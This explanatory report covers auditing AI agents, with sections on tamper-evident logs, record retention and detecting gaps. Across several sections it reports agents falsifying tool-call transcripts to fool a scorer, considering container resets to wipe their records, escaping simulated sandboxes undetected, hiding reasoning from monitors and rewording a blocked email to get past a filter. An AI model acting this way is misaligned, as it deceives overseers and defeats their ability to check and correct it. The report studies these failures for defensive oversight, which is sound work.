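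This experiment is informative because it compares a model's answer with its behaviour in the same situation. If investigators had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable, they would have got a reassuring answer, even though the model attacked anyway. If they had only read its chain of thought, they might have attributed the attack to an honest mistake.

A single answer may also be close to random. Jing told three models to require approval before anything dangerous and asked them to judge each of 150 proposed actions five times. The models let through 78.1% of the dangerous actions, counting a request for confirmation as permission. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Anyone who asks an agent whether its email broke a rule should at least ask more than once.

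### Reasoning that leaves no text

Even an honest chain of thought may be incomplete, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how UK AISI measured this ability by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested previously could only solve problems that would take six minutes.

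In another experiment, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would leave content out without being told to.

Rewording an email to get past a filter is surely easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so the office agent could have planned its retry without writing any of the plan down. In the technical report behind these findings, Taylor and colleagues say that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

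### When training rewards the reasoning text

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the model's chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what drives its behaviour. The chain of thought then becomes less useful as evidence.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read the chains of thought in part of the training for several recent models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to scan its training runs for such mistakes. Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing chains of thought in 8%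 of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little damage. It found no measurable difference between the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. Its monitorability score, a measure of how much the chain of thought reveals, also stayed fairly constant through the affected training.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases many of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its metric, g-mean², to make such measurements easier for others to repeat. G-mean² multiplies the share of true cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In some tests, researchers change something that affects the model's answer, then check whether a monitor can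 detect the influence from the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry about deploying these models that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. But its review describes a kind of damage that OpenAI's tests could miss. If a model mentions power-seeking goals in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader penalizes it only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning them while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

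With 1.5% of attempts affected, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million (0.015 × 0.001). The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, which makes the scenario look somewhat more likely than it should. Still, frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may exceed the training in most experiments on this question. OpenAI did not publish the size of its runs. Redwood Research gives about a 3% chance that the accident taught the models to leave out such goals or other worrying things. Even then, it thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal a damaging action when the model attempted one. People checking the model would lose earlier evidence of what it was inclined to do.

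Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that training on final answers alone can also change the reasoning text, and that new models learn partly from older models' outputs, including any bad habits in them. It thinks both effects may matter more than the accident.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

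A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't always visible in the text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%.

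These percentages come from different tests, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much. If it made the model more careful, the tests overstate how safely the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has also observed models reasoning more about how people oversee and score them, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

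For a deployer, records of real work are therefore better evidence than records of tests, provided that the agent can't easily tell the two apart. An agent that writes "this is probably a simulation" in a transcript isn't excused for what it does next. Mythos 5 reasoned this way while its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was at stake.

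### Two statements about falsified transcripts

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed from the July incident, or just over 7%. For those calls, the transcript shows something other than what the agent ran. The true share is probably higher, because the count came from an automated search that missed several cases METR found by other means.

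All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' preparations and reasoning were still visible in the transcripts, and the agents didn't seem to try to hide their reasoning. When they gave a reason to alter their transcripts, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR found no successful removal of earlier entries, but it couldn't rule out either this or larger falsification, because tampering that worked well enough might leave no trace.

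OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, seems to contradict this. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR had not seen that report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope, so neither document explains the difference.

OpenAI may have been referring to a separate log that the agents could not reach. METR's account makes this doubtful, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and METR writes that agents altered outputs in "our actual transcripts". METR also guesses that a grader checking how an agent had solved its task would have read transcripts like these.

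Another possibility is that both statements concern the same records but use different standards. If an agent states in its reasoning that it is about to falsify an entry, and its preparations are also visible, OpenAI might say that the log was unaffected, even though the entry was false, because a careful reader could work out what had happened.

Or, less reassuringly, the statement may be true of these runs because no grader or monitor read the transcripts, so an altered one couldn't have misled them. METR understands that OpenAI had no grader reading transcripts in this evaluation, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on it either.

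The public documents don't make clear whether OpenAI and METR mean the same records, though METR's description suggests they probably do. OpenAI could settle this by naming the logs its graders and monitors read, and comparing the 96 transcripts with a record from the host or the target machines. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that an agent can't tamper with a transcript from the harness.

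### A rule for combining the two

Another UK AISI experiment suggests that watching only an agent's actions, and ignoring its own account, would also miss a lot. According to 凤凰网科技, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment shows that a list of actions can be hard to interpret, but not that reading the reasoning would have caught the escapes the monitor missed.

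The agent's account is therefore worth keeping, but an admission should carry more weight than silence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs break a rule, and the agent's reasoning reveals the breach in 7 of them but also sounds incriminating in 5 of the 990 runs that followed the rule. A run with incriminating reasoning then has a 58% chance of being a real breach (7 of 12), while for the other runs the chance falls from the overall rate of 1% to 0.3% (3 of 988).

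If a newer model reveals only 2 of the 10 breaches, an incriminating passage still raises the chance of a breach to 29% (2 of 7), so it is well worth following up. But among runs without such a passage, the chance is 0.8% (8 of 993), almost the same as if nobody had read them. These numbers are invented, but they show why, as a model reveals fewer breaches, the absence of an incriminating passage loses its value as evidence long before the presence of one does.

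This leads to a simple rule: **use a record that the agent could not write to establish what happened, and use the agent's own account to decide where to look and what might explain it, but never to clear the agent.**

If the two sources agree, the investigator should check that the outside record didn't get its information from the agent. If they conflict about an event, the investigator should trust the outside record over the agent's account and investigate the mismatch. If only the agent's account exists, an admission is a reason to investigate, but a denial doesn't settle the question. A stated motive is a hypothesis, which the investigator can test by recreating the situation and seeing what the agent does, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

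In the office case, the mail server's copy shows what the company disclosed, and the gateway's log shows the blocked draft and who approved the second one. If the agent's reasoning includes a line about rewording the message to get past the check, the manager has good reason to suspect that the retry was deliberate, but the manager can conclude very little from the absence of such a line.

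## Protecting and keeping the record

A gateway on a separate machine keeps the office agent from rewriting its own log, but an administrator could still open the log after the customer complains and change "send blocked" to "draft saved". Somebody has to administer the machine, so the company can't rule out such an edit, but it can make the edit detectable.

The basic tool is a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any text, however long, into a short number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes, so there are about 10^77 possible values.

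### A chain of five entries

A hash stored beside each entry would achieve little, because the administrator could change the entry and then recompute its hash. A *hash chain* therefore combines each entry with the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed constant.

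Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function. It turns each entry into a number, adds the previous hash (0 for the first entry), multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The administrator changes entry 3 to "draft saved", which changes its number from 730 to 526.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:13, task received | 412 | 244 | 244 |
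| 2. 09:14, database query | 105 | 913 | 913 |
| 3. 09:15, send blocked | 730, then 526 | 791 | 243 |
| 4. 09:16, second draft awaiting approval | 268 | 183 | 907 |
| 5. 09:21, approved and sent | 951 | 958 | 746 |

For entry 3, the original calculation is (913 + 730) × 37 = 60,791, which gives 791. After the change it is (913 + 526) × 37 = 53,243, which gives 243. If the administrator changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 243 where the log has 791. If the administrator also replaces 791 with 243, the mismatch moves to entry 4. To remove the mismatch, the administrator must recompute every hash from entry 3 to the end.

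The toy function would be useless in practice. About one in a thousand alternative wordings of entry 3 would also give 791, and the administrator would soon find one. With SHA-256, the same search would take around 10^77 attempts.

The person checking must also hash exactly the same bytes as the recorder did. JSON, a common log format, allows the same fields to appear in any order, so a program that re-saves the log could reorder them and seem to have tampered with it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a format that permits only one way to write each event.

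### Lodging the latest hash with a witness

Recomputing a chain takes moments. An administrator who can write to the whole log can replace the last three hashes with 243, 907 and 746, and the forged chain will pass every check. Deleting entries 4 and 5 is even easier. The log then ends at 791, and nothing in it shows that it was ever longer. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. However, replaying detects entries missing from the middle of the log but not from the end.

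The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the company. Suppose that at 09:30 the recorder sends the company's auditor the message "5 entries, latest hash 958". The forged log ends in 746 and the shortened one in 791, so the auditor would detect either. The message does not reveal the contents of the emails.

A witness also catches a company that keeps two versions of its log and shows one to the auditor and the other to a court. Both versions can be valid chains, but only one can match the hash the witness holds.

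The protection covers only entries made before the last hash was lodged with the witness. If the recorder sends a hash every hour on the hour, someone who takes over the machine at 10:50 can rewrite the last 50 minutes of the log. The witness should ask questions when a hash is late, since a company that wants to alter its log could delay sending the hash.

### Signatures and keys that expire

The recorder adds a *digital signature* to each entry using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log file but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid entry.

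Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking doesn't account for who holds the signing key. A company that holds the key can rewrite its log and sign the new version just as validly as the old one. Signatures are more useful against a dishonest company when combined with a witness, because the company can't plausibly deny sending the witness a hash it signed.

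An intruder who takes over the recorder may also steal the key, and could then forge old entries as well as new ones. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a defence in 1997, which they called *forward integrity*. The recorder attaches to each entry a code that depends on a secret key. At regular intervals it computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one:

`K_(t+1) = F(K_t)`

F is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the key changes every hour, and an intruder breaks in at 11:20 and finds the 11:00 key. The intruder can forge anything from 11:00 onwards, but can't work backwards to the 09:00 key, and so can't alter the "send blocked" entry and give it a valid code. An auditor who has kept the first key can compute all the later ones and check the whole log.

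The scheme works only if the recorder erases its old keys, and a forgotten backup of those keys could let someone forge records. The first key also needs to be stored securely, out of the administrator's reach, because anyone who has it can forge the entire record.

### One entry among a million

Suppose the customer's lawyer wants proof that the 09:15 entry belongs to the log whose latest hash the auditor holds. With a chain, the lawyer has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. In a log of a million entries, this could mean a million steps.

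A *hash tree* makes the proof much shorter. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, remains. The recorder gives the root to the witness. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tamper-evident logs of this kind in 2009, and Nian and colleagues say they based their own treatment of integrity on that work.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to a tree of eight entries, the company hands over entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The lawyer hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 hashes are enough for a million entries, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes.

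The lawyer sees only one entry, so the company doesn't have to disclose the 999,999 entries about other people. Crosby and Wallach's design can also provide a short proof that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

### Two recent systems and their costs

The Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. It records each of an agent's actions in eight fields, including what the model proposed and which other agent requested the action, and links the events in a hash chain. It also groups the events into trees of 100 and links each tree's root to the previous one, so removing a whole tree breaks a link. It then records the result on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the system's overhead one layer at a time, over 10,000 simulated events.

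| What the recorder does | Typical time per event | Slowest 1% of events | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs or more | 272 |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 10 µs or more | 476 |
| Adds the hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs or more | 477 |
| Adds hash trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms or more | 512 |
| Adds signed messages for the blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30 ms or more | 512 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues summarise the full system as adding 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these totals include the plain log. Compared with a plain log, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The long delays occur once every 100 events, when the recorder completes a tree and signs a message. For the office agent's 4,800 log entries a day, the whole system would need less than two seconds of computing time. On five recorded runs of a real coding agent, totalling 38 events,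 it added about 14 microseconds per event.

The researchers also tampered with the log at ten positions. On its own, the chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on that entry. The trees detected those too, assuming the intruder can't also replace the trees' stored hashes. Only the hash on the blockchain exposed a second version of the log. These results follow from how the methods work, so the tests mainly show that the code does what it should.

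The structured fields also helped with searching. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant. A search of the right field returned just that result.

The design leaves out the model's chain of thought because its form varies between models, it may be confidential, and some providers may forbid logging it. This is a loss for investigators, but where the provider allows it, a company could store the reasoning separately and put only its hash in the log's chain.

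Ojewale and colleagues' design covers slower events, such as approving a dataset, training a model, deploying it or waiving a safety requirement. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, and months later the customer learns that it was unsuitable. The bank must then find out which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. Their free software library puts it in one hash chain, and its checking function reports the first entry that doesn't match.

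Ojewale and colleagues say the library takes modest effort to add, but they report no measurements. Nian and colleagues point out that the library tracks a model's life cycle rather than an agent's actions, so it would not record the office agent's blocked email. A company would need both kinds of log, with a shared identifier linking each action to the deployed version that took it.

### Public ledgers and simpler witnesses

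A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can edit it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with three simpler arrangements. A company can give signed hashes to chosen recipients. It can use a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time. Or it can use a transparency log, a public append-only list with a known operator, like the ones that record website certificates.

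They argue that with a blockchain, two parties in a dispute need not have agreed in advance on whom to trust. Lodging a hash for every 100 events would cost about $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. At those rates, the office agent's 1.2 million entries a year would cost about $83,000 on Ethereum or $28 on the other network.

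At $28, a blockchain ledger is affordable, but most companies would gain little from one. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be better when the auditor is known in advance. They did not test these alternatives. A blockchain also requires some advance arrangements. Whoever checks the record must know which account on the ledger belongs to the recorder, and must get the entry itself elsewhere, because the ledger holds only a 32-byte hash.

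The strongest case for a ledger is a dispute between two companies whose agents deal with each other, but even they could exchange signed hashes of their logs every hour instead. Neither company could then rewrite its log without contradicting a hash the other holds, or invent a hash from the other without the other's signature. This fails only if they never made the arrangement, as might happen when two strangers' agents meet once. For the office agent, sending a hash every hour to the auditor and the company's insurer would probably be enough, as long as someone eventually compares the hashes with the log.

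### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the harness writes "draft saved" when the policy check blocks an email, the chain will preserve that false entry. The falsified tool calls that METR found in about 7% of the transcripts it examined would also have had valid hashes, because they were false from the start.

An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the agent sends an email by a route the recorder doesn't watch, the hashes still match and no sequence number is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that an unmodified recorder was running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this. For now, finding the missing email requires comparing the log with another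 source.

An auditor who sees the word "verified" beside a log may read too much into it and stop asking whether the log was accurate in the first place.

### How long to keep records

Making a log tamper-evident doesn't preserve it. If someone deletes the log, the witness can prove that it existed but can't restore its contents.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, EU law requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 puts the same duty on providers. Both articles cover only logs that the company controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them. Banks and other financial institutions follow the record-keeping rules of their own sector.

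The duty to retain logs applies to those that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires, so it will matter little before December 2027. Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence. A company could keep its logs in an ordinary text file that any administrator can edit, delete the file after six months, and probably satisfy the wording of both Article 12 and the retention duty.

The OpenAI case gives an idea of how long records need to be kept. The earliest sign in the company's account, a file that an agent wrote to the package server, dates from 8 May 2026. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 73 days later. The table shows which records investigators would still have had on that day under different deletion periods.

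| Records deleted after | Oldest record left on 20 July | What would have been gone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 17 July | Everything in the rows below, and the break-in itself |
| 30 days | 20 June | The first file, the first message board and the first internet access in May |
| 60 days | 21 May | The first file and the start of the first message board |
| Six months | 20 January | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

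Losing the other records from May would have mattered much more than losing one stray file, because those records show that the model behind the attack was trained while agents were using the message board. If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, it could have reconstructed the attack but probably not how the behaviour began.

Even keeping records for six months might not have been enough, because the file from 8 May would have reached that age on 8 November, when OpenAI was probably still reviewing its agents' past activity. A company therefore has to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a problem. Spain's AI supervisory agency advises in its record-keeping guide against destroying records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation (AESIA, 2025). The same rule would be sensible for internal investigations, which usually start earlier.

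The organisations that agents act on also need to keep old records. The US Department of Education learned of the attempted hack of its site 100 days after it happened. If the department deletes its server logs after 90 days, it no longer had its own record of the attempt to compare with Transluce's evidence.

Model providers set their own deletion periods, which can differ between products and change with the contract. These periods can be very short, as with the 72-hour logs Google once offered. Suppose a provider deletes a conversation after 30 days and the office's customer complains on day 40. If the office kept no copy, nobody can recover what the model received. A deployer should therefore read its provider's current terms but keep its own transcripts rather than rely on those terms.

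IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test this by asking someone to find the records from a particular day five months ago.

When a company decides how long to keep records, the delays before problems surfaced at other organisations, such as the 73 days at OpenAI, are a better guide than the delays in its own past incidents. A company that deletes everything after 30 days will rarely be able to confirm a problem older than that, so its own statistics will make 30 days look sufficient.

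### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Keeping records for longer also means keeping more personal data, and customers can ask a company to erase theirs. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems applies unless data-protection law requires otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that the company is legally obliged to keep. The office agent is probably not high-risk, so its operator couldn't rely on the AI Act to refuse an erasure request.

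If the chain contains the full text of each email, deleting one email breaks every hash after it. Storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain avoids this. An entry might then contain the time, the recipient's organisation, the category of data, the reviewer's code number and a hash of the email. The company can delete the text without changing the entry, so the chain can still be verified.

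However, a hash alone may not hide deleted text. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, for example, and a computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. The recorder should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store the number with the text, and delete the two together.

Some rules can still be checked after this kind of redaction. If the approval entry and the sending entry carry the same hash, a checker can confirm that the employee approved exactly the text that went out, although nobody can read it any more. But nobody can judge whether a phrase like "the baker on Mill Lane" identified a customer, so it makes sense to settle any open complaint about an email before deleting it.

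Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's text with its own key, so that a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. A master secret generates a key for each group of events, and the group's key generates the key for each event. This makes disclosure convenient but erasure difficult, because the group's key can regenerate an event key that the company has destroyed. The master secret can also regenerate the group's key, so the company would have to replace both. A company that expects erasure requests would do better to give each customer an independent random key and destroy it on request.

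Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details, such as times, can be linked to a person. This uncertainty is another reason to put only a root hash on a public ledger, where nobody can delete anything.

Those who keep the record should also log who uses it. AESIA recommends noting who opened a file, their level of permission, and when and from where they opened it. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging each export of evidence as a further event in the chain. They also warn that companies should not use audit logs as an excuse to surveil their staff.

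The chain should also include deletions. AESIA wants someone to authorise and document each one, and in its example one person sets the deletion periods and another carries out the deletions. If the office's log shows that a named manager authorised the deletion of March's transcripts under the normal schedule, an investigator can accept that they are gone. If the transcript of the disputed email is missing and the log has no such entry, the investigator should find out who had access to it.

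## Finding gaps, and what can still be concluded

If the office agent's log has no entries between 14:00 and 15:00, either the agent did nothing in that hour or the recorder missed what it did. The hash chain is intact in both cases. To tell which happened, the company has to build something into the log beforehand or compare the log with another source afterwards.

Most gaps have ordinary causes. Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, list failing hardware, broken network links and developers who log an event at the wrong severity level, so that a monitor reading only serious events misses it. Some software also drops entries on purpose when it is busy, which engineers call load shedding. In one design, a media player may write only a fixed number of entries in each interval and replaces any further entry with a marker. The marker is good practice because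 a reader at least knows that something happened there.

### Telling silence from a gap

The easiest way to make gaps detectable is to number the entries. If the log jumps from entry 2,417 to entry 2,421, three entries are missing, although the numbers don't show what was in them. A checker can also use sequence numbers to establish that no action took place in an interval, as Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) note in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) gave syslog, a common protocol for sending log messages between machines, a standard way to number messages and detect missing ones.

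Numbering the entries doesn't reveal that the newest ones are missing, because there is no later entry to show the gap. The recorder should therefore also send a regular *alive signal* to another machine, with the number of its latest entry. If two signals a minute apart both give 2,417, the recorder was running and had nothing to write. If the signals stop, the company knows within a minute that it can't tell whether there was nothing to record or entries are missing. ATO Pathways, a catalogue of security requirements, includes a rule that a central log server must alert an administrator immediately if it loses contact with a machine it covers. The signal has to come from the recorder itself, because a machine can stay on after its recorder has crashed.

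Start and end markers serve the same purpose for the stages of a single run. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers but leave the problem open. In the office, the harness could write "policy check started" and "policy check finished: blocked". A start without a finish would point to a crash or a lost entry. If both are missing, the harness may have skipped the check or lost two entries. A closing entry with totals, such as "run finished: one block, one retry, one approval", would usually show which happened.

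A recorder can pass all these tests and still miss some of what the agent does, for instance because an update disconnected the recorder from the mail tool. *Planted test events* can reveal this. An auditor invents a customer, gives the agent a task that should end in a blocked email, and checks whether the block appears in the log. If 60 such events all appear, the recorder is probably losing less than 5% of events of that kind, because at a 5% loss rate all 60 would appear only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). The test doesn't measure losses of other kinds of event. It also has to look like ordinary work to both the agent and the staff who keep the log.

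The strongest method is *reconciliation*, which means matching the log against a source that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the gateway's log lists 470 emails for one day, the mail server lists 475, and 466 appear in both. The nine emails listed only by the server either bypassed the gateway or were lost from its log. The four listed only by the gateway may never have reached the server. If the two sources miss emails independently of each other, the number that both missed is about 4 × 9 ÷ 466, or less than one. But an agent that used a webmail site would bypass both, and the estimate would not account for those emails. A third source, such as the model provider's bill, might reveal that activity.

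### METR's search for missing transcripts

METR used reconciliation in its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It had transcripts of individual agents and a copy of the message board they had used to talk to each other. Since every message had an author, METR could measure how complete its transcripts were by drawing messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them.

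OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. In an early check, METR drew 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and found the author of only three of those 15. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the check on around 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. So METR had been studying less than a third of the relevant activity, even though the set of transcripts looked substantial.

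OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the board's name. Some were the same as before. METR discovered the falsified tool calls while working on this larger set.

METR drew another 100 messages and searched again. It found the agent and the exact action for 93 of them, the agent alone for six, and nothing for one. Some of the six came between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, which shows that those transcripts were probably cut short. Two fell in stretches that disappeared when the agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset. One agent had written both, and it later reasoned about seeing messages that it didn't remember sending. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because one message posted by a background script fits two categories.)

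METR concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. It used a separate method to estimate that 3–4% was lost to resets.

These figures are fairly uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. With 93 messages traced, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 86% to 97%. With 92, it would have run from about 85% to 96%. "A bit over 90%" is a sensible best guess, but the sample alone doesn't rule out 87%. For 99 of 100, the interval runs from just under 95% to almost 100%. Tracing 2,000 messages would have narrowed the first interval to about one percentage point on either side of the estimate.

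The check also has a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't remove. It measures the share of activity on one board, so agents that took part in the attack without using that board would be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server, but some agents also exchanged files on outside services. The sample would also miss any messages that agents deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running the package server. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted a significant number of messages, but it couldn't rule this out.

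The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR reconstructed these from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To test the method, it hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors for the steps without known times are probably somewhat larger, since known times tend to cluster and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse.

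Errors of a few seconds hardly matter in a history of an attack that lasted days, but they would in the office, where the approval and sending of a draft were only five seconds apart.

### How missing entries widen a conclusion

Suppose 1,000 of the office agent's actions needed approval, the log contains 900 of them, and 9 of those broke the rule. The log suggests a violation rate of 1% (9 of 900). But if all 100 missing actions complied, the true rate is 0.9%, and if none did, it is 10.9% (109 of 1,000). In general, with v recorded violations, m missing actions and N actions in total:

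`v / N ≤ true rate ≤ (v + m) / N`

The distance between the limits is m / N, the share of actions that are missing, so a more precise claim requires a more complete log. A company whose log shows a 1% violation rate can prove that the true rate is below 2% only if no more than about 10 actions in every 1,000 are missing. Without N there is no upper limit, so a count from the mail server is useful even when the emails themselves are gone.

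Assuming that the missing 100 actions resembled the other 900 may be reasonable if a disk failed at a random moment, but not if the gap and the behaviour have a common cause. For example, load shedding drops entries at the busiest moments, and an agent that keeps retrying a blocked email creates such a moment. An agent may also have a motive to create gaps. In the July incident, one agent considered triggering a container reset to wipe the recent part of its transcript, although METR saw no evidence that any agent managed to do this deliberately.

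The company can narrow the limits by reconstructing some of the missing actions from other sources. If staff reconstruct 50 of them and find 5 violations, the true rate must lie between 1.4% and 6.4%. If they chose the 50 at random, the best estimate is 1.9%, nearly twice the rate in the log.

### Why the better reporter can look worse

Comparisons are even easier to get wrong, because two companies rarely report the same share of their incidents. If company A has 50 incidents and reports 90% of them, while company B has 80 and reports 40%, A will report 45 and B will report 32, even though B had more incidents.

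| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Company B | 80 | 40% | 32 |

B has 1.6 times as many incidents as A, but A files more reports because it reports 2.25 times as large a share of its incidents. Anyone who sees only the reports will conclude that A's agents are more dangerous. A customer who picks the supplier with the fewest reports would choose B, and A would learn to report less.

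The same thing can happen within one company over time. If B cuts the number of incidents its agents cause by a quarter, from 80 to 60, but doubles its reporting rate from 40% to 80%, its published count rises by half, from 32 to 48.

Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate would correct this, but someone has to estimate the rate, for instance with planted events or a tracing exercise like METR's. A rough estimate is often enough. If B reports somewhere between 30% and 60% of its incidents, then its 32 reports mean it had between about 53 and 107 incidents, which is still more than A's 50.

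### Checking rules over a log with gaps

Software that checks rules usually assumes that its information is complete and correct. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out that this assumption often fails for autonomous systems in the real world, where sensors may be faulty. The simplest fix is to let the checker use three values: true, false and unknown.

Basin and colleagues use a three-valued logic named after the mathematician Stephen Kleene, in which an unknown fact affects the verdict only if the verdict depends on it. "A and B" is false as soon as either part is false, whatever the other part may be. "If A, then B" is true if A is false or B is true. Applied to the office's approval rule, for an email to an outside address, this gives:

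| Customer data in the email? | Earlier approval? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Yes | Comply |
| No | Unknown | Comply |
| Yes | No | Violate |
| Yes | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Unknown | No | Undecidable |

"No" in the approval column requires evidence that nobody approved the email, such as an unbroken run of numbered log entries with no approval among them. If the log has no approval entry but may be incomplete, the correct value is "unknown".

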